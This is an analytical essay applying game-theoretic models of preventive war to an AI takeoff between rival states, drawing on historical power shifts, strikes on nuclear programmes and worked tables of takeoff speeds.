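### Why states might race anyway

Even if holding back can be in a rising state's own interest, both states might still race, depending on how dangerous AI itself is. Suppose each state gets 50% of the benefits if both hold back or both race, but if only one races, it gets 90% and the other gets 10%. Any race, even by one state, carries some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

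If that chance is below about 44%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual restraint but neither has a reason to stick to it. Above 44%, a state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. This is a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is one.

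A trust dilemma is easier to escape, but each state still needs to be fairly confident that the other is holding back. It has to be at least 80% sure if the chance of disaster is 50%, but only about 53% sure if the chance is 60%. Two states that agreed that AI was dangerous would therefore need less verification, while two governments that thought the danger was small would probably race even if they could watch each other perfectly.

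Knowing more about a rival can also be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities. A team that can see it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety to get ahead. This weakens Kreps's case for openness, at least when governments publish their progress without agreeing on limits.

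In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Brundage thinks the United States and China also share an interest in keeping control of their AI systems and in stopping terrorists from stealing the most capable ones. An agreement on those points would make accidents less likely and might get both countries used to inspections. But it would not slow the shift in power, because a country can keep its AI secure and under control while using it to pull ahead.

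## Comparing the models with past shifts in power

The one-year rise in *p* needed for war was about three percentage points in some versions of the running example and nearly thirty in others, depending on who makes the demands. The historical record helps show whether power has ever shifted that fast between major states and, if so, whether the declining state attacked.

### How fast power has shifted between great powers

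According to figures Krainin reports from Powell's 1999 book, the largest one-year shift in power between two great powers from 1816 to 1990 was 6.8%, between Britain and Russia in 1925–26. Only 0.73% of great-power pairs that were not at war had a shift of more than 5% in a year.

These figures are based on measurable strength, which isn't the same as the chance of winning. But suppose a 6.8% shift would raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.568, with δ = 0.96. If the declining state makes the offers, the shift guarantees war only if fighting would destroy less than about 4% of all benefits. If the rising state makes the demands, the shift guarantees war whenever fighting would destroy less than about 53% of them.

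Britain broke off diplomatic relations with Russia in 1927 over alleged Soviet spying, but the two countries didn't fight. This seems to count against the version of the model in which the rising state makes the demands, though the 1926 figure may be misleading. A coal stoppage of about seven months roughly halved British steel output that year, and the usual indices of national power include steel production. Britain may have appeared to lose strength that it was about to regain, which would have given it no reason to attack.

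One-year figures also don't rule out slow shifts that add up over many years. At *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.99, a rise of about two points a year for twenty years satisfies Krainin's condition. At δ = 0.96, the rise has to average at least seven points a year, so the two powers would have to exceed the 1925–26 record every year for seven years.

The rise from 0.5 to 0.95 in the high estimate of AI's effect would average ten percentage points a year even if it took four and a half years. No shift in Powell's data is nearly that fast, so we can't tell from the history of great powers how a government would react. The rise to 0.56 in the low estimate would not be unusual over the same period.

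### Whether states attack when they expect to decline

Observed shifts are a poor test of the theory, because a declining state reacts to the shift it expects, and a war may prevent that shift from happening. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) tried to get around this problem by building a statistical model of states' future power and using it to estimate each state's expected chance of winning a later war. When a state's expected chance rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

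This is the most direct statistical support for the preventive motive, but it doesn't test the models' thresholds. The models predict peace for shifts below a certain size and war for shifts above it, whereas Bell and Johnson found that war becomes more likely as the expected shift grows. Both could be true if governments differ in their patience and in the losses they expect from war. War is also so rare that a large proportional increase in its likelihood may still leave it unlikely. If a pair of states had a one-in-1,000 chance of war each year, doubling the risk would raise it to only two in 1,000.

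Another limit is that a statistical forecast may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Data on who started each war can also miss preventive wars, because a state with a preventive motive may try to make its rival move first. In 1914, German leaders who wanted war with a rising Russia insisted on letting Russia mobilise before they did.

Expected decline isn't enough to cause war. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, only some of which led to war. Lee argues that the outcome depended on the declining state's military strategy, with war likely if its army planned to win quickly by manoeuvre and unlikely if it expected to wear the enemy down.

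In the models, a plan for a quick victory lowers the *d* that leaders expect. If they think war will destroy 5% of benefits instead of 20%, the one-year shift needed to cause war falls from 28 points to about eight in Powell's version. Such expectations can be badly wrong, as they were in 1914. The causation may also run the other way, because a government that already wants to attack has a reason to choose a strategy that makes war look less destructive.

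Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) offers a different explanation, the declining state's type of government. Authoritarian leaders of declining states had often preferred preventive war, but Schweller found that no democracy had ever started one. Democracies had instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces. Alliances, which the two-state models leave out, might explain some of the peaceful cases. But the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 makes it hard to rely on democracy as a safeguard.

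Individual wars are weaker evidence for the theory of preventive war than they may seem, because historians can find a preventive motive in many of them. Posen's *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) interprets Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine this way. Posen openly assumes the theory is valid and uses it to make sense of incomplete facts. That is a reasonable way to study a war, but it means the case can't count as evidence for the theory.

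### Why nuclear programmes are the closest comparison

A country that acquires nuclear weapons may greatly reduce what its enemies can safely do to it, and the change can come within a few years. Yet ten states have built nuclear weapons, and no rival bombed any of their programmes before they succeeded. This suggests that large, sudden shifts in power do not usually cause war.

Attacks on other countries' programmes have been more common. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks took place during wars already under way. Allied forces, for example, repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, and a large air raid in 1943 set back production by only a few months.

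The table compares what governments did with what the models would predict. The predictions are judgements made in hindsight, since nobody measured *p*, *d* or δ at the time.

| Possible attack | Likely prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Depends on who would set later terms | No attack |
| United States on China, 1961–64 | No attack, because the shift would be small and the risks high | No attack |
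| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | A strike, because there was one vulnerable target | Air strike |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | No attack if a deal could limit the programme | Temporary deal |
| United States on Iraq, 2003 | War only if Iraq might be hiding a programme | Invasion |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | A strike if retaliation looked weak and the delay long | Air strikes |

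### Strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. In the delay illustration, his prediction corresponds to a very low share for Israel after the shift, which makes even a risky strike worthwhile. This strike didn't look very risky, because Iraq was already fighting Iran and its programme depended heavily on a single reactor.

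The strike destroyed the reactor, but Iraq went on to build a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some because it didn't know they existed or where they were. A raid can therefore delay a shift in power and make the next one harder to detect.

The Syrian case allows an unusually close comparison because two governments considered attacking the same target. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a nuclear reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning. Israel then destroyed the reactor on its own, and few leaders condemned it. The military task was similar for both countries, but a nuclear-armed Syria would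 have threatened Israel far more than the United States.

Iran was a much harder target. Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set its programme back significantly, whereas Iraq and Syria had each had one main chokepoint. But by June 2025 Israel had severely weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. Retaliation looked less dangerous than it had for years. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later.

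The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. In the delay illustration, a state that expects its share to fall from 50% to 5% could accept an escalation risk of about 8% for a three-month delay, 26% for one year and 41% for two. The same attack could therefore be reckless or rational depending on which estimate was right, and officials still disagreed about that after the strikes.

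Inspectors also lost track of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. A country can move uranium before an attack, as it could a trained AI model, although a model is much easier to copy.

By the spring of 2026 the United States was fighting a wider war with Iran. Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, and oil prices rose 55%, according to Think Tank Weekly's *2026 W15* (2026). Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the strait. Participants at an international conference disagreed about how seriously the Trump administration had taken that possibility, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CoC Fifteenth Annual Conference Report 2026* (2026).

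Most of them did agree that the war had left most states no better off. The models include only the two rivals' losses, so an attacker that follows the models can rationally choose a war that greatly harms everyone else.

### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

If both sides had known the facts, the models would have predicted no preventive war over Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003, because Iraq was not about to gain power. That March, UN inspectors reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991.

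The hidden-investment model explains the case better, because in it a state may attack without proof if it expects to lose little from a war. If the Bush administration expected to lose the equivalent of one year's benefits from a war and ten years' from an Iraqi bomb, a 10% chance that the programme existed would have been enough to make attacking rational. But the war lasted until 2011 and killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, far more than the administration had led the public to expect.

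It may still be wrong to treat the war as a test of that model. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed how American leaders thought about threats, and many in the administration wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. Prevention was one motive, but it's hard to say how much it contributed.

### Attacks that governments rejected

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet chance of winning a war would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 over five years, with δ = 0.96. When the United States makes the offers, war is certain only if fighting would destroy less than about 10% of all benefits. When the Soviet Union makes the demands, the limit is about 40%. A war across Europe could easily have destroyed a share between these two limits, so the models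 don't give a clear prediction.

American leaders had practical reasons to hold back. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948. In 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

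Moral objections mattered too. NSC 68, a major policy paper of 1950, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The models don't treat moral objections separately, though one could count them as part of the cost of attacking. Some prominent Americans kept calling for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

President Kennedy considered attacking China more seriously. Fuhrmann describes options that included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In 1963, Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in helping. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the dangers of an attack. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided to let China test a bomb, which it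 did the next month.

The Chinese case probably supports the models best, because officials explicitly compared the size of the shift with what it would take to prevent it. It also shows how uncertain the benefit of a strike can be. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plutonium plant might have started a war without delaying the test.

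In the North Korean crisis of 1994, the American defense secretary, William Perry, considered North Korea's plutonium programme so dangerous that the government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". A war was expected to do great harm, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea agreed to freeze the programme in return for fuel and civilian reactors. The two sides had bargained over power itself, as Chadefaux recommends, but the agreement collapsed after eight years and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

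India came even closer to attacking. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war with Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if the strike had gone ahead. Indian officials said they held back partly because they feared international condemnation.

### What separates the attacks from the near misses

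In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for a general pattern in the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and they accepted serious consequences if the threat seemed great enough.

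This is hard to reconcile with the American decisions on China and North Korea, in which the expected costs of attacking clearly mattered. The political science site Good Authority explains that the dataset combines peacetime and wartime strikes. That may partly account for the discrepancy, because fear of starting a war can't deter states that are already fighting.

The delay illustration suggests another explanation. A state that expects to keep almost nothing will attack despite risks that would deter one that expects tolerable treatment. The historical pattern therefore supports the view that how a declining state expects its rival to treat it matters to whether it attacks.

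Fuhrmann also found that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though many democracies had considered building the bomb or had built it. He argues that other governments trust authoritarian leaders less. Alliances may also explain some of the pattern, since the United States was unlikely to bomb the nuclear programme of an ally like Britain.

### How players chose in a simulated AI crisis

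No government has faced this decision over AGI, so the nearest evidence comes from exercises. RAND ran one called Two Moonshots six times. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led participants through an acute crisis that also signalled larger changes to come from AI. Predd and colleagues found a link between belief in a lasting first-mover advantage and support for aggressive action, which fits the models. But the exercise did not assign beliefs at random, so people who already favoured tough policies may also have been more inclined to see the race as winner-take-all.

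The players also didn't have to live with the results. Real governments have often discussed attacking nuclear programmes and then decided against it, and Gandhi withdrew an order she had already approved. Recommendations in an exercise are therefore better evidence of the arguments officials would hear than of what a president would do.

### The shifts that never happened

The historical record leaves out states that decided not to seek more power because they expected an attack. Suppose 100 governments consider building a bomb. Sixty know that a rival would attack, so they never start. The other forty go ahead, and rivals attack four of them. A researcher who studies the forty programmes will find that only 10% provoked an attack, although rivals would have attacked 64 if all 100 governments had gone ahead.

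This bias also affects Powell's figures on great powers. Large shifts may be rare because economies and armies usually grow slowly, or because states avoid rises that would frighten their rivals. If the second explanation matters, peaceful shifts in the record are a poor guide to what would happen after a much larger one. Including attacks that governments considered and rejected, as Fuhrmann and Kreps did, helps only a little, because governments had no reason to consider attacking programmes that never started, and secret deliberations may never become public.

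AI could be less subject to this filter than nuclear weapons. A government considering a bomb programme knows that it may provoke an attack, and can decide against it for that reason. A company that builds a data centre thinks mostly about its customers and competitors. Commercial AI development could therefore take a country far into a dangerous shift in power before anyone in its government considers how a rival would respond.

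## Working through takeoffs of one, five, ten and twenty years

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.95, the high estimate for two nuclear powers. As in the running example, war would destroy a fifth of all benefits and δ is 0.96. The illustrative table applies both tests to climbs lasting one, five, ten and twenty years. It uses the length of the takeoff as *T*, which is accurate only if every gain in AI takes the same time to reach the armed forces.

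By Krainin's condition, war occurs no matter which state makes the offers if δᵀ × 0.95 − 0.5 is more than 0.25. If the rising state makes all the offers, war occurs when *p* is about to rise by more than 3.1 points in a year.

| Length (*T*, years) | δᵀ × 0.95 − 0.5 | Rise per year (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9600 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.412 | 45 | War under any protocol |
| 5 | 0.8154 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.275 | 9 | War under any protocol |
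| 10 | 0.6648 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.132 | 4.5 | War if the rising state makes all the demands |
| 20 | 0.4420 × 0.95 − 0.5 = −0.080 | 2.25 | Neither condition holds |

People would usually call a one-year takeoff fast and a five-year one slow, but both lead to war here. The dividing lines fall at about 5.8 years if the declining state makes the offers and 14.4 years if the rising state makes the demands. (In the twenty-year case the discounted war value peaks after only two years, but the left side of the condition is just 0.002 even then.)

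War is better than waiting for the declining state by a much smaller margin in the five-year case than in the one-year case. A war today is worth 10 years of benefits to that state. The most it could get by waiting is 6.76 years of benefits if the climb takes one year, 9.51 if it takes five and 12.37 if it takes ten.

### How easily the results change

If the declining state makes the offers, whether a five-year climb guarantees war depends on differences in *d*, δ and *p* that are too small for anyone to estimate. The climb no longer guarantees war if *d* is 0.22 instead of 0.2, if δ is 0.95 instead of 0.96, or if *p* ends at 0.91 instead of 0.95.

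The next table gives the longest steady climb from 0.5 to 0.95, in years, that still leads to war. The first three columns of results hold under any protocol.

| Cost of war (*d*) | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.85 | Rising state makes the demands, δ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.9 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| 0.2 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 14.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.35 | None | None | None | 10.4 |

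Raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the limit at δ = 0.96 from 5.8 years to 0.6, so even a one-year takeoff no longer guarantees war. If *d* is above about 0.31, no climb to 0.95 is fast enough to guarantee war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Two analysts who both expected a one-year takeoff could differ that much only because they disagreed about whether war would destroy 20% or 30% of all benefits.

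The last column changes much less. If the rising state will dictate terms, a five-year takeoff leads to war at every value of *d* in the table. So for takeoffs of about five years, the bargaining protocol matters more than a few years' difference in the forecast.

Production delays can also lead to different outcomes in the one-year and five-year cases. With wartime-style production, a one-year takeoff gives a *T* of 4.5 years, which is still short enough to guarantee war. With the same delays, a five-year takeoff gives a *T* of 8.5 years, which guarantees war only if the rising state makes the demands.

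The starting balance has a large effect. Suppose one state has a monopoly on AGI and a 95% chance of winning a war, but its rival's chance will rise from 5% to 50% as it catches up. This is another 45-point rise, but here the rise guarantees war if it takes less than about 12.5 years, more than twice the limit for two equal states. The monopolist expects 19 years of benefits from fighting now, while waiting ten years would leave it with at most 18.35 years of benefits.

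This helps to explain why *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The calculation for a two-year delay favored the attack to prevent a monopoly, so the monopolist's attack looks better only if it would permanently stop the rival from catching up. Even a 95% chance of winning against a nuclear-armed rival would require the ability to disarm it.

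### A fast takeoff that changes little

Now suppose AI gives the rising state better targeting and cyber operations, but its rival's nuclear forces remain secure, so *p* rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. If the rise takes one year, the left side of the condition is 0.96 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.076, far below 0.25. Even an instant jump would raise it only to 0.1. For a one-year rise of this size to guarantee war under any protocol, the war would have to destroy less than about 7% of all benefits.

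If the rising state makes the demands, a rise of ten points in one year is still enough for war. Spread over five years, the same rise is only two points a year, and neither condition for war holds. A one-year takeoff that ends at 0.6 therefore leads to war only if the rising state makes the demands, as does a ten-year takeoff that ends at 0.95.

Faster takeoffs probably also produce larger shifts in power. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani warned that a very fast takeoff could leave adversaries less time to adapt and open dangerous windows of vulnerability. A slow takeoff gives the declining state time to build more submarines or catch up in AI. If ten years of such efforts held the final *p* to 0.8, the rise would average three points a year, just under the threshold even if the rising state made the demands. The first table uses a final *p* of 0.95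 for every takeoff length, which probably exaggerates the danger of the slower ones.

### Four quiet years and then a jump

A takeoff could also leave the military balance unchanged for years and then transform it. Suppose *p* stays at 0.5 for four years and jumps to 0.95 in the fifth. For each year, the table compares what the declining state would get by attacking with the most it could get by letting the jump happen. Both are measured in years of total benefits from that date. The figures are again illustrations.

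| Year | Left side of Krainin's condition | Attack now | Never attack | Advantage of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 10 | 9.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 10 | 8.86 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 10 | 8.19 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.376 | 10 | 7.49 | 2.51 |
| 4 | 0.412 | 10 | 6.76 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 | −5.00 |

The incentive to attack is strongest in year 4, just before the jump, and is gone a year later. The left side in year 0 is the same as for the steady five-year climb, but the war starts at a different time. With a steady climb, the declining state attacks at once because its rival gains nine points in the first year. When *p* stays flat until the jump, the declining state loses nothing by waiting, so under either protocol it attacks only in year 4.

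A twenty-year takeoff would lead to war in year 19 if its whole military effect came in the last year, even though a steady twenty-year takeoff meets neither condition for preventive war. The government therefore needs to know when the fastest part of a takeoff will come, as well as how long the takeoff will last.

Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and that this may reduce the risk of preventive war. They think war would become especially likely if there were clear evidence that a rival's leading AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. On the path in the table, such evidence might not appear until about year 4. The declining state would then have very little time to check the evidence, negotiate or prepare an attack.

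Nobody is likely to know the date of a jump in advance. Suppose instead that there is the same chance each year, *h*, of a jump from 0.5 to 0.95. The rising state could accept nothing until the jump and then fight, a plan that is worth this much today:

19δ*h* / [1 − δ(1 − *h*)]

If this is more than 15 of the 25 years of benefits at stake, the declining state would get less from peace than the 10 it could get by fighting. At δ = 0.96, that happens when *h* is above about 16%. If the rising state makes the demands, 7% is enough. Under this kind of uncertainty, the incentive to fight is equally strong every year until the jump comes.

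### What Delaney's argument needs

In the September 2025 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney argues that the approach of superintelligence creates an unusually severe commitment problem. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier treaty, because by definition nobody could punish it. Delaney thought a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage. In Delaney's view, rivals could not accept that advantage, but they could accept superintelligence itself and might welcome a share of the wealth if they could trust the offer.

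One reader, who had looked into the question for part of a year, replied that the chance was below 10% because reliably destroying a rival's ability to retaliate would be so hard. This disagreement matters a great deal in the models. Suppose *p* would rise to 0.95 with a decisive advantage and to 0.6 without one. The table shows how likely the advantage would have to be to lead to war, with *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.96 as before.

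| Length (*T*, years) | Chance needed under any protocol | Chance needed if the rising state makes the demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | None, because a rise to 0.6 is enough |
| 5 | 91% | 16% |
| 10 | No chance is high enough | 61% |
| 20 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Delaney gave no upper limit, and any chance above 52% would guarantee war over a one-year takeoff under any protocol. The reader's 10% is far below that threshold. For a five-year takeoff, a chance between 50% and 91% leads to war only if the rising state makes the demands, and 10% doesn't lead to war under either protocol. For a ten-year takeoff, war requires a chance above 61% even if the rising state makes the demands.

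But a country with a decisive advantage presumably would make the demands, since it could impose whatever terms it liked. That is a good reason to give the last column more weight, and it makes Delaney's argument considerably stronger. The models support the claim that such an advantage could make an attack rational, but they can't show that the advantage is likely. The case for war also weakens quickly as the takeoff gets longer.

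The probability that matters is the rival's own estimate. Patell and Guest note that a rival might doubt both that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States is on course to gain one. A government that was 70% sure such an advantage was possible, and 70% sure that the United States was on course to gain it if so, would put the overall chance at 49%, just below the threshold for a one-year takeoff. The rival might also doubt that the United States would use the advantage to destroy it, and so expect better terms after the shift.

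Another reader expected governments to see superintelligence not as a new nuclear weapon but as a harmless commercial product whose military uses would develop gradually, much as those of computers did. This would be a strong objection if the military effect were in fact gradual. But if it only appeared gradual, the rival's estimate of *p* would stay low for a while and then rise suddenly, much like the path with four quiet years.

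In a later article, Delaney argued that the danger depends on the speed of the takeoff. A very fast takeoff could be over before a rival noticed it, and a very slow one might never produce a decisive advantage, but one lasting months or years would leave the rival time to respond. The models support most of this, since a declining state doesn't attack over a shift it fails to foresee, and a small final *p* fails the any-protocol test at any speed. But they don't support a minimum length for a takeoff that a rival could respond to, because they assume that a state can attack as soon as it decides to. A real government that needed three months to prepare could not stop a two-month takeoff.

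Delaney's essay recommends greater transparency but warns that learning more about a rival's AI could make a government more worried. The path with four quiet years is an example. The declining state attacks in year 4 if it learns about the coming jump in year 3, but if it doesn't learn until year 5, it is too late to attack. Transparency would prevent the war only if it revealed a smaller or slower shift than the government had feared, or let the two states verify an agreed limit.

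### Whether slowing or pausing AI would help

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes two ways a takeoff could cause war. It might leave no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in maintaining, or leaders might fail to find one that exists. The models cover only the first. They leave out stress, national pride and leaders' misunderstanding of their position, and Cotton-Barratt expects rapid change to make failures of the second kind more likely.

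The models are consistent with much of what the essay says about the first danger. Cotton-Barratt points out that states mostly keep their promises today because they will have to deal with one another again, and that a country far enough ahead might no longer fear retaliation. That is why the condition for war can hold during a shift in power but not in an unchanging rivalry. Cotton-Barratt also worries that a leading country might attack a weaker one to stop it from developing dangerous technologies, much like the AGI monopolist.

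The essay recommends early agreements to share the power that AI brings, not just the benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. In the models, sharing power also helps because it lowers the final *p*, which makes a promise of future benefits easier to trust.

Cotton-Barratt thinks a persistent slowdown in AI progress would help, although it's hard to identify actions that would produce one. In the first table, lengthening a takeoff from five years to ten removes the reason for war if the declining state makes the offers, and lengthening it to twenty removes the reason under both protocols. Lengthening it from one year to five leaves a reason for war under both, though the five-year case is close to the threshold. A modest slowdown of a very fast takeoff might therefore achieve little by itself.

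Cotton-Barratt warns that a temporary pause could make matters worse if progress afterwards were more explosive. Suppose a ten-year climb to 0.95 is paused for its first five years, but research or chip production continues out of sight, and the rising state then catches up with the original schedule. The whole rise takes five years, at nine points a year. A shift that would have led to war under only one protocol now leads to war under both. Without the catch-up, the pause would delay the same ten-year climb and its danger by five years.

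Cotton-Barratt adds that a well-timed pause could help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of the situation. Going by the models, they could use the time more specifically to agree on a lower final *p*. A ten-year climb that stopped at 0.8 would meet neither condition.

Slower progress would also reduce the problem of private information. Cotton-Barratt expects states to have more secrets about their technology, and more valuable ones, when that technology changes quickly. The tests in the tables assume that both sides know the path of *p*, so they don't account for the danger from private information.

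The effect of a takeoff on the overall risk of nuclear war is very uncertain. Cotton-Barratt observes that someone who knew nothing about the mechanisms might think a tenfold decrease and a tenfold increase equally likely. The average of those two outcomes would still be about five times the current risk.

### Common errors in applying the tests

The conditions are sufficient for war in the models but not necessary, so a takeoff that fails to meet one of them can still lead to war. Krainin's condition gives 0.132 for the ten-year climb, which is below the threshold of 0.25, but the same climb leads to war if the rising state makes the demands. The twenty-year result shows only that this rise in *p* does not force a war by itself, since other causes could still produce one.

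Another error is to absorb *T* into the length of a bargaining round. If an analyst treats the twenty-year climb as one round but keeps the yearly discount factor, the one-step test gives 0.96 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.412, which appears to imply war. Discounting over all twenty years gives the correct figure, −0.080. Dividing a one-year takeoff into 52 weekly rounds makes the one-step test miss the danger. When the rising state makes the demands, the threshold hardly depends on the length of a round. It is 3.13 points a year with yearly bargaining and 3.07 with monthly bargaining.

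Powell's condition implies that patient leaders are more prone to start preventive wars than impatient ones. In the sensitivity table, lowering δ from 0.96 to 0.85 cuts the longest dangerous shift at *d* = 0.2 from 5.8 years to about 1.5. The exception is a strike that only delays the shift. Leaders may also start wars for private reasons, and Cotton-Barratt suggests that some might do so to secure their own power with the help of AI. A low δ doesn't represent this conflict of interest between leaders and their countries.

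An analyst who can freely choose every number can reach almost any conclusion. For the same climb from 0.5 to 0.95, the longest shift that guarantees war is almost 44 years with δ = 0.99 and *d* = 0.1, but less than two months with δ = 0.85 and *d* = 0.3. Anyone using the tests should choose ranges for δ and *d* before looking at takeoff forecasts, and report which results hold throughout those ranges.
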